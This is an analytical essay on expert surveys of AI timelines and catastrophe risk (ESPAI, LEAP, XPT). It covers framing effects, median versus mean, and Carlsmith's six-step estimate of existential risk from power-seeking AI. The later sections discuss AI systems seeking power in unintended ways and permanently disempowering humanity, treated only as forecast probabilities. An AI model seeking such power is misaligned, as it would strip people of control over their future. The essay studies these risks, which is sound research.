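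*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows that the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts is already present in the raw answers, so curve fitting and averaging didn't create it. Among respondents who gave probabilities for fixed dates, the median chance within twenty years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL.

One defence of the respondents, that an occupation is more than a bundle of tasks, works only if they took "task" to mean a short, separate piece of work, like most of those on the survey's list of 39. A surgeon, for example, also has to decide which task comes next, notice when something has gone wrong, and take responsibility for the patient, so a machine might beat surgeons at each separate step and still be unable to run the operation. But running the operation is a task too, and ESPAI's definition of HLMI covers "every task". Respondents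 may well have pictured only short tasks, but in that case they were forecasting something easier than HLMI.

The preambles also differ. AI Impacts told only the HLMI respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". FAOL respondents could allow for wars, pandemics and economic collapse, which could push their dates back. If both groups had the same beliefs about technology and differed only in this assumption, the chance of FAOL within twenty years would be at least the chance that science avoids a major disruption for that long, multiplied by the chance of HLMI if it does. The median answers were 2% for FAOL and 30% for HLMI, so AI researchers would have to think a major disruption to science within twenty years was at least 93% likely. Using the averages of the raw answers (12.3% for FAOL and 34.7% for HLMI) lowers this to about 65%, which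 is still implausible. The preamble might explain a few years of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain most of it.

A third difference is the questions that came just before. FAOL respondents had already given dates for automating truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They had also named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last automated, most often one in computing or mathematics. They couldn't sensibly then give a date for all occupations that was earlier than they expected for that one. HLMI respondents weren't asked to think of the hardest task, so they could easily have read "every task" as "more or less every task".

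The order of the questions may also have changed what respondents pictured. Grace and colleagues suspect, from testing the questions, that some people include physical work when they think about occupations, such as truck driving, surgery or shop work, but not when they think about tasks. They also suspect that some respondents estimated when machines would be adopted across the economy, despite the instruction to think about feasibility.

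Adamczewski found that respondents' probabilities of FAOL by 2080 and by 2100 formed two large clusters, one near zero and one near certainty. The HLMI answers didn't split this way. The FAOL split could reflect some people judging feasibility and others adoption, but people who understood the question identically and simply disagreed could produce the same pattern. In either case, the aggregate forecast of 2116 falls between the two groups and matches few respondents' views.

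Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap. The preceding questions and the different readings seem more likely to explain it than the preamble, but several things changed at once between the two versions, so ESPAI can't separate their effects. AI Impacts could test this by asking some people about FAOL without the list of occupations, and others about HLMI after having them name the hardest task they can think of.

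The FAOL respondents had thought about specific jobs first, which may have made their date more accurate. It may also have made their date too late, because people can fail to imagine how a machine would do a particular job even if it could. Adamczewski treats the two questions as versions of one question and merges the answers.

### Naming a year or naming a probability

A survey can ask when the same event will happen in two ways. In the *fixed-probabilities* framing, respondents get three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and say how many years it will take for the event to become that likely. In the *fixed-years* framing, they get three dates, such as 10, 20 and 40 years from now, and say how likely the event is to happen by each. AI Impacts randomly assigns half of its respondents to each framing, and each person keeps the same framing throughout the survey.

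Both halves are describing points on the same kind of curve. If a group thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within twenty years, it shouldn't matter whether we supply the 50% and ask for the twenty years or do it the other way round. These are the median answers from 2023, as Adamczewski reports them before any processing:

| What respondents gave | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed probabilities:** years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
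| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| **Fixed years:** chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | Not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | Not asked | 10% |

Half the respondents were asked when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would become 50% likely, and their median answer was in twenty years. The other half were asked how likely HLMI was by given years, and their median answer was only 30% after twenty years and didn't reach 50% until forty. After Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers and averaged them, the first group's 50% date was about 2040 (17 years away) and the second group's was about 2057 (34 years away). The published date of 2047 is a compromise between the two.

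Combining the two kinds of wording gives four answers to what sounds like one question. The median 50% date is about 2043 for all tasks with fixed probabilities, 2063 for all tasks with fixed years, and 2093 for all occupations with fixed probabilities. For all occupations with fixed years, the median chance is still only 10% in 2073, so the 50% date is unknown but well after that.

The effect also appears for ordinary jobs, such as retail salesperson. Respondents in the fixed-years half gave a median chance of 50% by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities half, about 85% of respondents put the 50% date at 2043 or earlier, so 2043 was an unusually late answer in that group.

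Zhang and colleagues found the same effect in 2019, when fixed probabilities produced timelines 57% shorter than fixed years. In their model that included both demographics and features of the survey, framing was the only significant predictor of whether someone gave early or late dates. In ESPAI 2023, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, but the framing respondents received made a difference of 17 years.

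The fixed-years half seems to have shifted the whole probability curve later. Their median answers were a 10% chance of HLMI within 10 years and 50% within 40 years, while straight lines between the medians of the fixed-probabilities half give about 23% and 77%. The raw medians don't show the common tendency of unsure people to give probabilities close to the middle of the scale. That would have flattened the curve, making the fixed-years answers too high for the near future and too low for the distant one.

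Another possible cause is that respondents who think HLMI will never arrive can easily enter 0% three times, but have no obvious way to express that view when asked for a number of years. Some entered enormous numbers, and the average answer for the 90% date was about 457,000 years. Such numbers barely affect the median, so this would explain the gap only if many doubters entered fairly small numbers instead.

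The way the questions direct attention is probably more important. When asked "In how many years will there be a 50% chance?", respondents only have to choose a date, since the wording presupposes that the chance will reach 50%. When asked "How likely is it within twenty years?", they have more reason to consider why it might not happen. People also have a stock answer to the first question. Müller and Bostrom noted that predictions about AI tend to cluster around 25 years away, whenever they are made, and there is no equally familiar number for the chance of HLMI within two decades. Both explanations are plausible, but there is little direct evidence for either.

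Grace and colleagues say they don't know which framing is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. That is reasonable, but it means the 2047 date depends partly on how they chose to divide the sample. Differences in framing also make surveys harder to compare. Müller and Bostrom used only fixed probabilities, the framing that produces earlier dates. If they had asked half of their respondents about fixed years, they would probably have reported a date later than 2040.

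### How the HLMI date moved

The aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey, and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. The title of AI Impacts' report on the 2024 round describes advanced AI as coming "sooner than we thought", so forecasts seem to have kept moving earlier. AI Impacts was still describing the 2024 results as "coming soon" in October 2025, so readers saw them well after the researchers had answered.

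The 13-year drop between 2022 and 2023, which attracted a lot of attention, is smaller than the 17-year gap between the two framings and much smaller than the 69-year gap between HLMI and FAOL. If wording alone can move the date further than a year of dramatic progress did, it's fair to ask whether the drop means anything.

A survey whose wording biases the answers can still show whether forecasts have changed, because the bias cancels out when we subtract one result from another, as long as it stays the same. AI Impacts kept its questions nearly identical and gave the two framings equal weight each time, so the wording is unlikely to have caused the shift to earlier dates between 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues also report that in 2023 even the fixed-years half, who give later dates, put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years for both halves combined in 2022. The 2022 figure included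 the earlier dates of the fixed-probabilities half, so the fixed-years half must have moved its forecast earlier by more than three years.

The size of the change is harder to interpret, because the effect of the wording seems closer to multiplying people's estimates than to adding a fixed number of years. If one wording doubles everyone's estimated wait, it also doubles any change in that estimate. If a group then shortened its estimate by a third, the drop would be 8 years under one wording (from 24 to 16) and 16 years under the other (from 48 to 32).

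The results show some sign of this. The 50% date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, while the one for FAOL moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. Counted from 2023, however, the wait for HLMI fell by 35%, from 37 years to 24, and the wait for FAOL fell by 34%, from 141 years to 93. The wait until the 10% date for HLMI also fell by about a third, from six years to four, though rounding to whole years makes this figure crude. Three similar ratios from one pair of surveys could be a coincidence. If they aren't, the finding that researchers cut their expected wait by about a third is more robust than either set of dates.

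Small changes deserve much less trust, and the one-year change between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, is too small to distinguish from a difference in analysis. AI Impacts first reported the 2022 date as 2059, then changed it to 2060 after minor corrections to the code and data. Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the 2016 answers using their own way of combining forecasts and got 2058 instead of 2061.

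Even if researchers' opinions really did change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the reason is unclear. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in that period, as did two widely publicised open letters about the dangers of AI. Researchers may have learned something about the technology, been influenced by the mood around them, or both. The 50% dates for the 32 specific tasks in both surveys moved earlier by only one year on average, and 11 of them moved later. Most of those dates were less than ten years away to begin with, so a one-year shift isn't trivial, but it is proportionally smaller than the shift for HLMI.

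### Asking the same people again

Zhang and colleagues were the first to resurvey people who had already forecast human-level AI. In 2019 they contacted all 352 people who had answered ESPAI in 2016. Eighty-four replied, and 49 gave answers that could be matched with their earlier ones. These respondents saw the original ESPAI definition and the same framing as before. Their aggregate 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076.

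With so few people, that change isn't statistically significant, but it does cast some doubt on how stable the wider results are. Zhang and colleagues also surveyed a fresh sample of conference authors. The combined forecast from 289 of them was 2060, almost the same as the 2058 from ESPAI's 2016 respondents, even though the new sample had the easier definition, which required only 90% of tasks and didn't mention cost. This could be because opinion had become slightly more pessimistic, or because people respond to the general idea of human-level AI and don't weigh the details of a definition carefully.

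In 2019, forecasts for nearer milestones moved, although the forecast for human-level AI did not. Respondents put a 50% chance on an AI writing a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034, 25 years earlier than the 2016 date of 2059. In 2023, researchers brought HLMI forward by 13 years but the average task by only one year. Respondents probably don't work out a date for HLMI by adding up what they expect from individual tasks.

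LEAP follows a larger group of people over time, but its AGI date can't yet show a trend. The title of the Forecasting Research Institute's post says that experts and superforecasters "update their AI timelines", but the repeated question was about AI's effect on society by 2040. It used the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver to rank technologies by their impact. Credit cards are at level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity at level 8 (the century), agriculture at level 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at level 10. Panelists assigned probabilities to the levels in summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026.

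A total of 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%. The superforecasters' most common choice changed from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" in 2026, when 43% chose it. In the latest round, experts on average gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10.

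That is a modest shift, though the question and the panelists were the same. Individual panelists' answers changed more than the averages did. Over nine months, 15% raised their expected level by more than one point, roughly the difference between credit cards and electricity, and 11% lowered it by more than one point.

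## Asking for the probability of a catastrophe

Researchers who are surveyed about when AI will reach a milestone get some feedback, because machines reach or miss smaller milestones every year. Those who expected slower progress can notice their mistake and adjust. People who estimate the chance that AI will wipe out humanity get much less feedback, because extinction can happen only once and would leave nobody to score the forecasts. Philip Tetlock, known for his research on forecasting, held pundits accountable by having them predict something measurable by a deadline, then waiting to see whether they were right. The economist Tim Harford (2026) points out in *The problem with P(doom)* that waiting is not a fully satisfactory way to test a prediction that all humans will die.

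Survival would also provide little evidence about whose forecast was better. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction by 2100 a 5% chance and another gives it 0.1%. Their probabilities of survival are then 95% and 99.9%. If people are still around in 2101, the evidence will favour the less worried forecaster by a ratio of only 1.05 to 1, even though their estimates of extinction differed by a factor of fifty.

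The true probability may also be tiny, and most people have little practice with tiny probabilities. They can picture the difference between ten years and a thousand, but risks of 1% and 0.01% both feel very unlikely. Surveys also usually combine extinction with other outcomes, so a single number covers several different events.

### What ESPAI asked

In 2023, AI Impacts asked every ESPAI respondent two questions about disaster, and nearly all of them answered both. In one, it asked them to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100% among its possible long-run effects on humanity, including "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In the other, near the end of the survey, it asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts gave each respondent one of three versions of this second question at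 random. The general version asked about "future AI advances" causing this outcome. Another gave the cause as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the third added "within the next 100 years" to the general version.

| Question in 2023 | Number who answered | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run effect, assuming HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, general version | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
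| Extinction or disempowerment through loss of control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The share of respondents who answered 10% or more was 38% for "extremely bad" effects and between 41% and 51% for the three versions about extinction or disempowerment. Grace and colleagues in one place describe the 41% to 51% as the share who gave "greater than 10%", but this must be a slip. If 51% of a group had answered more than 10%, the group's median would also be more than 10%, and none of the medians was above 10%.

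The 51% must belong to the loss-of-control version, the only one with a median of 10%. That median is twice as high as the others, but it would have fallen below 10% if two in every hundred respondents had answered 5% instead of 10%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a slight change in opinion tends to move the median from one round number to the next.

The means show more reliably that naming a cause raised the answers. In 2023, the mean for the loss-of-control version was 3.2 percentage points higher than for the general one, a gap that chance alone would produce less than one time in a hundred with samples of this size. In 2022, it was 4.8 points higher. It should not have been higher in either year, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Respondents may have found a disaster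 easier to imagine, and so more probable, once the question described how it might happen.

This matters because AI Impacts infers from the three versions that researchers as a whole put the total risk, from every cause and at any time, at 5% or more. Its reasoning is that the total must be at least as high as the risk within a century or the risk from one particular cause, and separate random groups put each of those at 5% or more. This holds if people's answers are consistent. But by the same reasoning, the median of 10% for loss of control implies a median of at least 10% for the general version, and the people who were asked that version gave a median of 5%.

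Adding a 100-year limit to the question left the median unchanged and lowered the mean by less than two points. Respondents may think most of the danger falls within this century, which would fit their forecast of a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. They may also have chosen a number that felt right for an AI catastrophe and paid little attention to the deadline.

The two kinds of question produced a larger inconsistency. On average, respondents gave "extremely bad" effects a 9% chance, but gave extinction or disempowerment nearly 17% across the three versions. Yet extinction was the survey's example of an extremely bad effect, and respondents gave the 9% on the assumption that HLMI gets built, which should raise the estimate if anything. Grace and colleagues call the answers to the two questions close, which is true of the medians but not of the means.

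Some respondents may believe that humanity could lose power permanently without the outcome being extremely bad, for instance if machines ran the world well. The format probably matters too. A respondent who put 20% on extremely bad effects had only 80% left for the good, neutral and mildly bad effects listed beside them. The later question asked for one number and listed no alternatives.

Whether researchers appear to have become less worried also depends on which of the two questions is used. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean for "extremely bad" effects fell from 14% to 9%, and the share answering 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. But the mean for the general extinction question rose from 15.7% to 16.2%, and the loss-of-control mean fell from 20.5% to 19.4%. Only about 150 people answered each of these last two versions in 2022, so sampling noise could hide a drop of three or four points.

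### Why the mean is three times the median

The general version's median of 5% and mean of 16.2% come from the same 1,321 answers. Similarly, if eleven people answered 0%, 0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 80%, the median would be 5% and the mean would be about 16% (179 divided by 11).

The two most worried people account for 130 of those 179 points, and the mean of the other nine answers is 5.4%. Low answers can't offset such high ones, because a probability can't go below zero. If all five people who answered less than 5% had answered one in a million instead, the median would still be 5% and the mean would fall only from 16.3% to 15.9%.

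The median alone doesn't show that a minority of researchers consider disaster about as likely as not. But readers who see only the mean may think that 16% is a typical researcher's view, when well over half of the researchers gave a lower number.

### Extinction or disempowerment

AI Impacts added "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" because it was interested in any outcome that would effectively end humanity, even if some people stayed alive. The question is reasonable, but its answers can't be separated afterwards into extinction and disempowerment. One researcher might answer 5% because she sees a 4.9% chance that machines take over and keep humans around, and a 0.1% chance that everyone dies. Another might reverse those two probabilities. Both would answer 5%, although they would probably disagree about what governments should guard against.

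Grace lists this among the survey's most serious limitations. She sees some evidence that extinction makes up only a small part of the total. A number of respondents wrote in other kinds of disaster when they had the chance, and in her experience AI researchers often worry more about things other than extinction. The median for extinction alone could be 4% or 0.5%, so it is not safe to summarize the result as "AI researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction."

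The word "disempowerment" is vague. If a dictator used AI to rule the world permanently, almost everyone would have lost power, but a human would still be in charge. Some respondents would count this as disempowerment of the human species, and others wouldn't.

Asking about each outcome separately avoids the problem, and the answers can differ a lot. The XPT asked about extinction and about catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity. The median domain expert gave a 6% chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 and a 20% chance of catastrophe, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The median superforecaster gave 1% and 9%.

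### One in fifteen million

In 2023, Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute reported the most worrying evidence about such numbers. Alongside the XPT, they had surveyed 912 members of the public, all college graduates. The graduates came largely from the UK and the US, according to Bridget Williams, who wrote about the tournament with the institute. When asked in the ordinary way, they gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100, and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

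In a follow-up survey, Karger and colleagues showed respondents from the same sample ten examples of events with known odds, such as a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000), and a newborn becoming a US president (1 in 10 million). They then asked them to fill in the X in "1-in-X" for each risk. The median was now 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

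That makes the estimate 750,000 times lower for all causes and 600,000 times lower for AI. In ESPAI, changing the framing of the HLMI question only doubled the expected wait.

Karger and colleagues changed two things at once by showing respondents the examples and asking for odds instead of percentages. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement argued about which change mattered. Some pointed to the examples, several of which describe extremely rare events. Another thought odds would have this effect with hardly any examples, because people mostly see odds used for things like lotteries and percentages for things like elections. One proposed testing this by giving some people rare examples written as percentages and others more ordinary examples, such as rolling a five on a die, written as odds.

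The new medians were close to one of the examples, the 1 in 10 million chance of becoming president. This suggests that respondents used the list as a scale and rated extinction as slightly less likely than a very rare event. When asked for percentages, they had a scale from 0 to 100 and picked a number near the bottom. In both cases they may have been expressing the same belief, that extinction is very unlikely, without having a particular number in mind.

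The lower figure isn't obviously better. If the chance of extinction from all causes is 1 in 15 million over the 78 years to 2100, and the risk stays constant, humanity can expect to last more than a billion years. That is several times as long as mammals have existed, and it is hard to believe given that we have nuclear weapons. The experiment is good evidence that the public's percentages are unreliable, but it doesn't show that the true risk is one in millions.

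The result is harder to apply to experts. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team but that the effect was probably smaller for the XPT's participants, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. A critic agreed but replied that an effect of six orders of magnitude could be much smaller among experts and still be large. If the new format lowered experts' answers by a factor of only ten thousand, the XPT's AI experts' estimate would fall from 3% to three in a million.

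The experiment came up again in 2025 in a dispute over LEAP. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* cited the 750,000-fold change as proof of how much wording can bias a forecast. One of LEAP's authors replied that this was a problem with measuring very low probabilities, not with question wording in general, and that LEAP was running its own tests of framing. The distinction is fair. Most of LEAP's forecasts concern events with middling probabilities, so the criticism doesn't apply to them, but it still applies to forecasts of extinction.

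### Whether 5% means 5%

The graduates said 5% and then one in 15 million, but Grace argues in the AI Impacts FAQ that the AI researchers in ESPAI are unlikely to say 5% when they mean something minuscule. Someone whose real guess is 0.0001%, and who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would naturally enter 0% or 1%, and "it's hard to see how you would get to 5%".

This is a good argument about rounding, and it has some support from the XPT, where 7 of 163 forecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at exactly 0 (Grilo 2024, *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*). A few may have thought it impossible, but the others presumably rounded down.

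But the argument works only if people have a number in mind before anyone asks, and the graduates probably didn't. By Grace's reasoning, people who think the chance of extinction is one in 15 million should have answered 0% or 1% in the original survey. Their median answer was 5%, which rounding can't explain. They probably chose a number that seemed suitably small on the scale in front of them. AI researchers are more used to numbers, which Grace and colleagues suggest might reduce the effect, though they accept that it could still be present to some extent.

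Grace has a stronger argument, based on the rest of the distribution. If researchers who answer 5% really mean less than 1%, she asks, what do those who answer 10% or 50% mean? Someone who enters 50% is clearly not trying to express one in a million. It would also be odd if many researchers sincerely believed the probability was above 10% but hardly any believed it was around 5%.

As with non-response, this argument casts more doubt on the median than on the large minority with high estimates. For "extremely bad" effects, 58% of respondents gave 5% or more and 38% gave 10% or more, so 20% gave at least 5% but less than 10%. If two in five of that 20% really meant a tiny number, the true median would drop below 5%. But even if all of them did, 38% of respondents would still have given at least 10%, and the mean would fall only from 9% to about 8%.

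Grace also argues that if comparisons with rare events reliably lowered people's estimates, researchers would lower theirs as they thought more about the subject and came across such comparisons. But those who have thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines give similar or somewhat higher estimates. This is weak evidence, because people who already find the danger plausible have more reason to keep thinking about it.

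She is right that the experiment is a single, surprising result and that nobody has shown the lower answers to be more accurate. AI Impacts is unusually well placed to settle the matter because it already assigns versions of its questions at random. It could give a few hundred researchers the list of rare events and ask them to answer in the form "one in X".

### LEAP's ninth wave

The Forecasting Research Institute avoided the compound outcome when it surveyed LEAP's panel about catastrophe between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a global catastrophe as the death, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period, or over 800 million people at today's population. Panelists forecast the probability of such a catastrophe from any cause and of one directly caused by AI. They also considered two scenarios for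 the end of 2030, a slow one in which AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

These are the median expert's probabilities of a catastrophe caused by AI. The figures without a scenario come from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| Assumption about AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
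|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts were willing to use fractions of a percent, and they gave higher estimates for longer periods and faster progress. This makes it less likely that they were just picking a small number that sounded sensible, though it doesn't show that their estimates are right.

LEAP's 5% by 2100 and ESPAI's 5% are for different events and come from different groups of respondents, so the match could easily be a coincidence. LEAP asked about a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, a much lower threshold than extinction, so its experts would presumably give extinction alone less than 5%. ESPAI's question includes a takeover in which nobody dies, which LEAP's leaves out.

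The median expert put the probability of a catastrophe from any cause at 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, or 15% by 2100 if AI progress is rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute also calculated AI's share of the total risk for each person, which is better than dividing one median by another, since the two medians may come from different people. The median share was about two-thirds with rapid progress and 30% with slow progress. Some panelists argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others thought that dangers unrelated to AI were substantial. If AI helped someone design a virus, the two groups might disagree about whether AI had caused the pandemic.

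The institute compares all three of LEAP's groups on a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put the probability at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the median member of the public at 35%. The superforecasters were therefore more pessimistic than the experts, although superforecasters in the XPT had put the probability of AI-caused extinction at about an eighth of the AI experts' figure. Superforecasters seem to accept that AI will do serious harm but doubt that it will cause extinction.

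The XPT's public sample of graduates put the probability of extinction from AI at 2%, about five times the superforecasters' estimate, while LEAP's public sample put the probability of the less severe event at half the superforecasters' estimate. The samples and questions differed, and the surveys were four years apart, but the results suggest that people without forecasting practice give probabilities in too narrow a range, too low for likely events and too high for very unlikely ones.

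Harford suggests that we might learn something about larger risks from smaller losses, which we can observe. LEAP's smaller event suits this approach because it could happen fairly soon. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that the event, if it ever happens, will happen by 2035. Combined with the experts' 62% probability for the event, this implies roughly a 31% chance by 2035, so evidence could arrive while most of the panelists are still working. It is less clear how much we would learn about extinction. Panelists most often expected the smaller event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and a forecaster who predicted these correctly could still be wrong about extinction.

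The Forecasting Research Institute has also begun putting similar questions to AI models. In September 2026 the median of four leading models was 0.47% for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2050 and 2100 figures are more than double those of the LEAP experts. The models' individual estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The models were presumably trained on many of the same arguments and surveys that the human forecasters drew on, so their answers are not independent evidence. The institute justifies using them partly on the grounds that a model has matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark, but a model can be scored only on questions that resolve soon, and those scores can't show how well it judges risk by 2100.

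A survey can define "catastrophe" to include far smaller events than LEAP did. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study published in 2026, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years on current trends. LEAP's median expert had put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%. Most of this difference probably comes from the definitions. The Delphi study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights (University of Queensland, 2026). The probability therefore depends largely on whichever of these is easiest to reach. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. Five years at that rate would come to more than $100 billion,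 although AI would be responsible for only part of it.

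## Splitting a forecast into steps and conditions

A survey that asks directly for the probability of a catastrophe gets one number from each person and few clues about how they reached it. Organisers can instead split the question into parts, ask for a probability for each part, and calculate the overall probability from those. Forecasters call this *decomposition*.

When several things all have to happen, we multiply. The probability of A and B is the probability of A times the probability of B given A, meaning the probability we would give B if we knew that A was true. When an outcome could happen in different circumstances, we average its probability across them, weighting each by how likely that circumstance is. Suppose there is a 30% chance of rain, and a bus has a 50% chance of running late if it rains and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance that the bus runs late is 0.3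 × 50% + 0.7 × 10%, or 22%.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Joseph Carlsmith used multiplication to estimate the risk from AI systems that seek power over people. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, considered systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion, and that make plans using a fairly accurate picture of what gaining power would achieve. He gave a probability to each of six claims about the years up to 2070, assuming each time that the earlier claims were true:

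1. Timelines: it becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. High-impact failures: some systems in use do seek power in this way and cause, say, more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
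5. Disempowerment: the problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. Catastrophe: this loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be (95%).

The running product falls from 65% to 52%, 21%, 14%, 5.4% and finally 5.1%. If Carlsmith's probabilities had been ten points higher at every step (with the last capped at 100%), he would have got 12.7%. If they had been ten points lower, he would have got 1.6%. Few people could say with any confidence whether a claim like "alignment is much harder" is 40% or 50% likely, but differences of that size at every step can change the result by a factor of eight.

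Carlsmith tried low and high estimates for each step and got overall probabilities from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%.

### How multiplying can mislead

A chain of steps gives the probability of one route to the outcome, and there may be others. Someone might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or a system that doesn't meet Carlsmith's definition might still seek power. Carlsmith accepts that his product is a lower bound, and says he would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit the six steps. Others give the missing routes more weight. The forecaster Eli Lifland, who reviewed the report, put the chain at 30% but the chance of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35–40%.

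People may also treat the steps as more independent than they are. Two events that each have a 50% chance will both happen 25% of the time if they are independent, but 50% of the time if a single underlying fact causes both. Carlsmith's steps probably share causes, since a world that deploys risky systems despite strong warnings is also more likely to respond badly once the damage starts. His method allows for this because each probability assumes the earlier claims are true. But respondents have to imagine a world where those claims hold, and someone who finds the early steps implausible may answer the later ones with today's more reassuring world in mind.

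Splitting a forecast into many steps can make the final probability too low, a problem that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, calls the "multiple stage fallacy". Most people are reluctant to give a probability close to 100% to any claim about the distant future. If they give 80% to each of six steps, the combined probability is 26%. If an organiser then splits each step in two and they still give 80% to each, the combined probability for the same event falls to 7%.

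Carlsmith replies that asking for a single number has the opposite problem, because people can overlook how many things have to go wrong. In the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he told a critic that he didn't see giving up decomposition as the solution. As a partial check, he reworked the argument into three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This doesn't show much, since he already knew his six-step answer and admits he had got used to thinking in those six steps. Giving the long and short versions to different people would be more informative.

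Lifland and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, object that Carlsmith's chain requires every step to go wrong before disaster happens, so humanity survives if any one of them doesn't. They think it may be more natural to list what has to go right. If survival depends on six things and we give each an 80% chance, the chance of survival is 26% and the chance of disaster is 74%. Cautiously assigning 80% to each step can therefore produce a low or a high estimate of risk, depending on which list is used. Carlsmith's appendix restates his steps in positive terms, but a single piece of good news is still enough for survival, so the restatement doesn't answer the objection.

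### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their own probabilities, and twelve gave overall estimates, ranging from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, from Soares. Six gave 2% or less and six gave 3.5% or more. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, also tried the exercise in the Alignment Newsletter. He entered his numbers without looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, then decided he had underestimated high-impact failures and raised his estimate to about 4%.

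Forecasters can reach the same total while disagreeing about the individual steps. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team both arrived at 2%. Wallace thought such systems were unlikely by 2070 but very dangerous if built in those conditions, while the engineer thought they were nearly certain but expected us to avoid high-impact failures. News that powerful systems were arriving early should therefore raise Wallace's estimate sharply but barely change the engineer's.

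| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters (median) | Kokotajlo | Wallace | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% | 77% | 10% | 90% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 75% | 30% | 80% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | 90% | 95% | 10% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 95% | 75% | 90% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% | No answer | 70% |
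| Product of the steps | 5.1% | 0.2% | 44% | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| Overall estimate given | 5% | 1% | 65% | 2% | 2% |

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, gave an overall estimate 21 percentage points higher than the product of the probabilities he gave for each step. He was worried about the multiple-stage fallacy, and his overall estimate didn't have to equal that product.

The superforecasters in the table took part through Good Judgment, a forecasting company. They first answered alone, then challenged each other on a shared platform, and made their final updates in May 2023. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, compares their answers with his own. They were more worried than he was about timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty, and gave those three together twice his probability. But they thought it about fifty times less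 likely that high-impact failures, disempowerment and catastrophe would all follow. Most of this gap comes from disempowerment, which they put at 5% and Carlsmith put at 40%.

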